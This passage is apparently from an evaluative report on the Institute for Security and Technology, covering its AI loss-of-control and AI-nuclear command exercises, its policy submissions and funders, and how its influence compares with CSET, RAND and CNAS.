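IST concluded that existing crisis plans may be too slow for such events. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues later cited two exercises as showing "a very real knowledge and perception gap" about loss of control. That claim overstates what such exercises can show. IST had designed the April scenario to be confusing and gave people unfamiliar roles, so even well-informed participants were certain to be somewhat confused. The exercise was better suited to finding questions, and IST used it to plan its research on loss of control.

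The July exercise in the Rocky Mountains was a stronger test in one respect, because the people who disagreed over who should act might face that question in reality. A former defence official told IST that military wargames rarely produce such insights because they don't routinely include companies.

### AI and nuclear command

IST worked on nuclear weapons and AI before it worked with AI labs on general risk. In 2018 it began a joint project on AI and international security with a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, according to IST's *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. A discussion of how states were modernising their NC3 systems followed in January 2019.

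The largest event so far took place in Washington on April 10, 2025, with more than 60 officials, technical experts and people from civil society. The speakers included Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led US Strategic Command, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. At a dinner beforehand, guests heard from Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the US Air Force staff officer in charge of nuclear deterrence, and Kathryn Harris of Scale AI, according to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields*. It matters that serving officials attended, because they could use what they heard in their work whether or not IST published it.

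The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) contains the material the participants received. IST built four possible worlds by varying how far states put AI into nuclear systems and how well they agree on rules:

- In the "AI Stability Zone", AI is widespread, but nearly all nuclear powers follow a declaration started by the United States and China, and no AI may change or recommend targets.
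- In the "AI Arms Race", states use AI to update target lists in real time, with no shared rules.
- In "Human Controlled Stability", states keep AI to supporting jobs such as logistics and maintenance.
- In "Asymmetric Instability", the United States and China hold back while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do not.

Groups worked through 18 questions. They had to name the decisions between 2025 and 2030 that would lead to each world, the safeguards that would reduce its risks and the ways to gain military advantage more safely. They then considered three uses of AI: warning of an attack, advising commanders and adjusting targets. The scenarios steered the discussion somewhat, because they gave people who expected AI to make warning systems more reliable less material to support their view. Three of the four include near-disasters caused by AI errors, and even in the two stable worlds some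 experts doubt that human control would survive a crisis.

IST reported that the workshop had identified problems with the reliability, testing and security of AI systems, with balancing transparency against secrecy, and with military doctrine. It did not publish a joint view on which uses of AI states should rule out. Agreeing on one may have been too much to expect in a single day with so many people, some of whom could not discuss classified facts.

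With money from Longview Philanthropy, IST planned an executive committee and four working groups for the second phase of its AI and NC3 initiative, according to IST's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). The groups cover competition in AI, views from other countries, technical trends, and norms. Their members and advisers held a plenary session in Washington on May 11, 2026. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, chairs the group on views from other countries, according to IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026). In February 2026, IST also announced the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, which is meant to improve the decisions of practitioners who work on both AI and nuclear policy.

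### What IST asked governments to do

In its annual report for 2025, IST wrote that its collaboration with labs and researchers was "playing a major role in real-world policy processes". Its examples were two public comments and a contribution to a plan for AI governance by the Paris Peace Forum, a non-governmental organisation. These show that IST took part in policy processes, but not that it played a major role.

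IST sent the first comment to NIST on March 14, 2025, about draft guidelines for preventing the misuse of powerful AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the letter, which draws on Kangeter's work on malicious use. IST asked NIST to add a practice for checking whether a developer's efforts to find and reduce misuse work. It also asked for more on insider threats and explained how good risk management might pay for itself. The request for performance checks is the most valuable, because a developer could otherwise follow every step in the guidelines and not know whether it had prevented any misuse. IST later counted the letter as an example of its SL5 research informing policy, though the task force did not finish its draft standard until the end of that year. IST cites no passage that NIST changed in response.

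The same month, IST responded to the White House's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan by proposing six objectives for a national strategy. IST lists this submission among its achievements too, again without identifying anything in the plan that came from it. Even if part of the plan matched IST's proposals, that would be weak evidence of IST's influence, because other companies and groups may have proposed the same thing.

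The partnership with South Korea is more promising as evidence. IST reports that the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body, is using IST's frameworks to develop an "AI Risk Map". That would be a public institution choosing IST's method for its own product, much as Brazil did with its ransomware task force. So far, only IST has reported this. If the Korean institute published a map that cited IST's categories, it would be crediting IST itself, and outsiders could see how much of IST's work it had kept.

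IST has since moved into questions that depend more directly on government power. It lists projects on export controls for AI chips and on how antitrust cases involving AI should take account of national security. The antitrust project could affect several of IST's corporate donors. Governments make both kinds of decision in public and often explain them in writing, so it should be easier to check whether IST's advice influenced them than whether it influenced an AI lab's private choices.

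## How outsiders judge IST and how it compares with other think tanks

No one appears to have published an independent evaluation of IST's work as a whole, though Charity Navigator rates its governance and reporters have followed what became of the ransomware recommendations. Most outside opinion of IST comes from foundations explaining why they funded it and from officials who have worked with it.

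### Funders, officials and journalists

In June 2022, the Hewlett Foundation's notice of a $1 million grant to IST described the group as a bridge between Silicon Valley and Washington that had "grown in reach and influence". Hewlett had used almost the same words in a notice of February 2020, when IST was still called Tech4GS and its Ransomware Task Force did not exist. Apart from the group's name, the main change was from "security" to "cybersecurity". The 2022 description therefore doesn't show what Hewlett thought of the task force's report, which was published in 2021.

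Kelly Born, then director of the Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative, mentioned IST's "vital work on ransomware" and credited it with a "critical bridging role". IST published these remarks in *The Hewlett Foundation Cyber Initiative Renews Commitment*, and Born was explaining a grant from the programme Born directed. Hewlett was more guarded about its own achievements. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, it asked whether its grants had created the growing interest in cyber policy or merely benefited from it, and answered that "we did both". Hewlett spent $163.6 million on the programme. If Hewlett can't separate its own effect from the wider trend, IST will struggle to do so with far less money.

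Other funders have mostly described a problem they want IST to work on. Carnegie Corporation's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* explains a December 2025 grant for the AI-nuclear accelerator by saying that most nuclear experts in universities and civil society lack the technical knowledge to judge how AI will affect deterrence. IST is to train 25 to 30 mid-career specialists a year, partly at bootcamps in Silicon Valley. Carnegie had already funded IST in June 2021 to study how new technology affects nuclear stability. The second grant suggests that Carnegie was satisfied with the first, but Carnegie doesn't say what the first achieved. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Institute for Security and Technology* lists $400,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 but gives no reason for the grant.

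Officials have tended to praise particular projects. Jen Easterly's remarks at IST's anniversary event in 2022 are the best example. The compliments in IST's annual reports are weaker evidence because IST selected them and some of the speakers are anonymous.

Some of the officials and journalists best placed to assess IST have accepted awards from it. In February 2025 IST and the US Chamber of Commerce held the second annual Cyber Policy Awards, with Microsoft, an IST donor, as presenter. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the winners included people behind CISA's campaign for safer software design, leaders of the Counter Ransomware Initiative from eight countries, a team of government cryptographers and five *Wall Street Journal* reporters. Michael Daniel, a co-chair of IST's own Ransomware Task Force, also won. There is nothing improper about this, and the guest list is decent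 evidence that IST can bring people together.

### Evaluations and rankings

The closest thing to an outside evaluation is a review of Hewlett's whole cyber programme, which made 344 grants over ten years. Hewlett commissioned it from a consulting firm, whose staff interviewed people at the foundation, grantees, consultants and other funders. Nearly all of them had some stake in a favourable answer. In the executive summary of Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), the firm named four "anchor think tanks", which Hewlett had picked for larger, longer and more flexible support:

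- the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- the R Street Institute
- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)
- the CyberPeace Institute

IST is not among them. Its omission is some evidence of Hewlett's priorities but little evidence of the quality of IST's work, since a short summary of 344 grants was bound to leave out most recipients.

Informing Change also doubted whether the think tanks would have enough money to last once Hewlett's programme ended in 2023. IST has survived so far.

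Rankings are even less informative. On Think Tanks' *100 Think Tanks to Watch 2025* (2025) lists organisations that other think tanks and people in the field admired and nominated, and the compilers stressed that they had not assessed anyone's performance. IST is not among the US entries, but neither are RAND, CSET or the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. IST's absence is therefore weak evidence about its standing in security policy.

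Academic research has largely missed IST because of timing. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026), a draft working paper, traces citations among about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. Its 231 think tanks include RAND and CNAS, which a 2020 index ranked ninth and sixteenth, but not IST or CSET. Even if the paper had included IST, its data would have covered only the first eight months of officials' citations to IST's best-known work, the ransomware report published in April 2021.

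The study still helps show what a citation count would measure. It estimates that every extra thousand documents a think tank published went with about 19% more citations from other think tanks, and a doubling of revenue with about 14% more. These are correlations, and better-known think tanks may find it easier to raise money. Even so, a small organisation that publishes a modest number of reports each year would probably score badly, however good the reports were.

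### IST beside CSET, RAND and CNAS

IST mainly convenes practitioners and writes up what they conclude. CSET, which opened in early 2019, describes its output as "data-driven research", and its analysts publish under their own names. RAND carries out large studies, many for government clients, and runs federally funded research centres for the Pentagon. CNAS is closer to a traditional Washington think tank, with resident experts who write and comment on policy.

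IST and RAND are also partners, and some of their apparent competition for influence is a division of labour. IST's SL5 Task Force, for example, builds on RAND's security levels. RAND's Jim Mitre also gave the keynote at the launch of IST's survey of national security practitioners and policymakers, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

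All four have received money from Coefficient Giving, most of it when the funder was called Open Philanthropy. The table compares one grant to each, along with two rough measures of visibility.

| Think tank | Main approach | Open Philanthropy grant | In Kim and colleagues' study | Witnesses at two House hearings on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IST | Convening practitioners | $240,597 for work on AI chip export controls | No | 0 |
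| CSET | Data-driven research | $55 million over five years | No | 0 |
| RAND | Large commissioned studies | $2.5 million gift | Yes | 0 |
| CNAS | Resident policy experts | $5.1 million over three years | Yes | 0 |

The figure for IST comes from Open Philanthropy's list of grants and understates the total because it leaves out the funder's support for the SL5 Task Force. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the CSET grant, awarded in January 2019, and Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records the grant to CNAS.

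The grants are a poor guide to annual budgets. RAND is by far the largest of the four, yet its gift was smaller than CNAS's grant. But the grants do show how differently IST and CSET started. CSET's grant was worth $11 million a year, more than IST's revenue in 2025, its best year. With that much guaranteed income, a research centre can hire analysts and let them work on a question for years. IST has had to fund its projects with smaller grants, and borrowing outside experts' time is a sensible way to work on that budget.

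Grant pages reveal little about why a funder prefers one think tank to another. In its note on the RAND gift, Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by the past work of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, at CSET, the White House and elsewhere, which is a judgement about a person as much as an institution. CSET's staff reviewed the page about their own grant before the funder published it, so grant pages are not neutral assessments, even for large grants.

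Formal roles are harder to compare. RAND's Pentagon-sponsored centres give it a standing relationship with the officials who use its studies. IST's nearest equivalent in government is its seat on the Counter Ransomware Initiative's advisory panel, which brings access but not regular commissioned work. IST may be better placed with the AI labs, since their engineers helped to draft the SL5 standard, but neither the panel seat nor the drafting work is evidence of how often its advice was taken.

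### Whom Congress called on AI

Two recent House hearings on AI and cybersecurity offer limited evidence of whom lawmakers consult. For the first, on December 17, 2025, the written testimony came from Google, Anthropic, the encryption company Quantum XChange and the venture capital firm Seven Hill Ventures. Google and Anthropic offered first-hand knowledge that no think tank could have. *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (Hansen, 2025) describes how Google protects its own AI systems, and Anthropic's Logan Graham explained how the company had disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored group that used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations.

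The second hearing took place on June 4, 2026. Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, lists witnesses from Google, Corridor (a software security company), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a civil liberties group) and the Frontier Model Forum (a non-profit supported by six big AI developers). Across the two hearings, six of the eight witnesses worked for companies and a seventh spoke for an industry body.

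Congress may value IST and its peers more than this sample suggests. Megan Stifel of IST testified on ransomware before the same cybersecurity subcommittee only six weeks before the June hearing, and adding her hearing to the sample would put IST ahead of the other three. The subjects of the AI hearings also favoured companies, which build the models and see the attacks. Committees choose witnesses partly for what they want colleagues, reporters and voters to hear, so an invitation is an imperfect sign of whose advice members follow.

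CSET sent no one to the June hearing, but Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, cited its work in his written statement, which the committee published together with Joyce (2026), *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*. He cited a 2025 paper by CSET's Andrew Lohn on whether AI will help cyber attackers more than defenders. Lohn had testified on AI and cybersecurity at an earlier House hearing. A research centre's influence usually becomes visible through public footnotes like Meserole's, which cite papers that analysts publish under their own names.

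### What the counts miss

A convener's influence is less likely to show up in citations. The law behind the Joint Ransomware Task Force echoes IST's wording without naming IST, so a citation count would miss what is probably IST's clearest success. A search for "Institute for Security and Technology" could also miss the Senate committee's report, even though it quotes the Ransomware Task Force.

IST might also get no credit for the SL5 work, because a lab that adopted the draft controls could credit RAND or NIST, whose work the task force built on, or credit no one.

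Much of the contact between experts and lawmakers also happens outside hearings. Andy Ogles, the subcommittee's chairman, said at the start of the June session that the committee had held round tables and briefings with leading AI labs and cyber companies. Informing Change concluded that the policy contribution of the think tanks in Hewlett's programme was hard to capture because so much of the exchange was informal or confidential.

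Citations are also biased towards certain kinds of evidence. Kim and colleagues found that when government bodies cited documents drawing on scientific research, think tanks were the most common source among those examined. That favours CSET and RAND over IST, whose reports often rest on the judgement of the people it convenes. Party control probably matters little to this comparison. House committees were more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks when Democrats held the majority, but the study found no clear effect for non-ideological think tanks, the group in which it places RAND and CNAS.

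IST can therefore reasonably argue that testimony and citations understate its influence, but so can its rivals. RAND and CSET staff also brief officials privately, and researchers from Hewlett-funded think tanks have gone on to government jobs. The argument changes the comparison only if the counts miss more of IST's influence than of its rivals'. That is plausible, given how IST works, but nobody has measured it.

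Behind-the-scenes influence is also hard to test for, because citations could be absent whether IST had such influence or none at all. Comparing the companies that join its working groups with those that stay away wouldn't show whether IST made the difference, since a lab that sends engineers to a security task force probably cared more about security to begin with. IST could test its influence better by recording, before a project starts, what it hopes each participating institution will change, and afterwards asking the participants to say publicly what they did and why. Some labs and agencies would refuse, but the answers from the rest would be better evidence than another count of recommendations.
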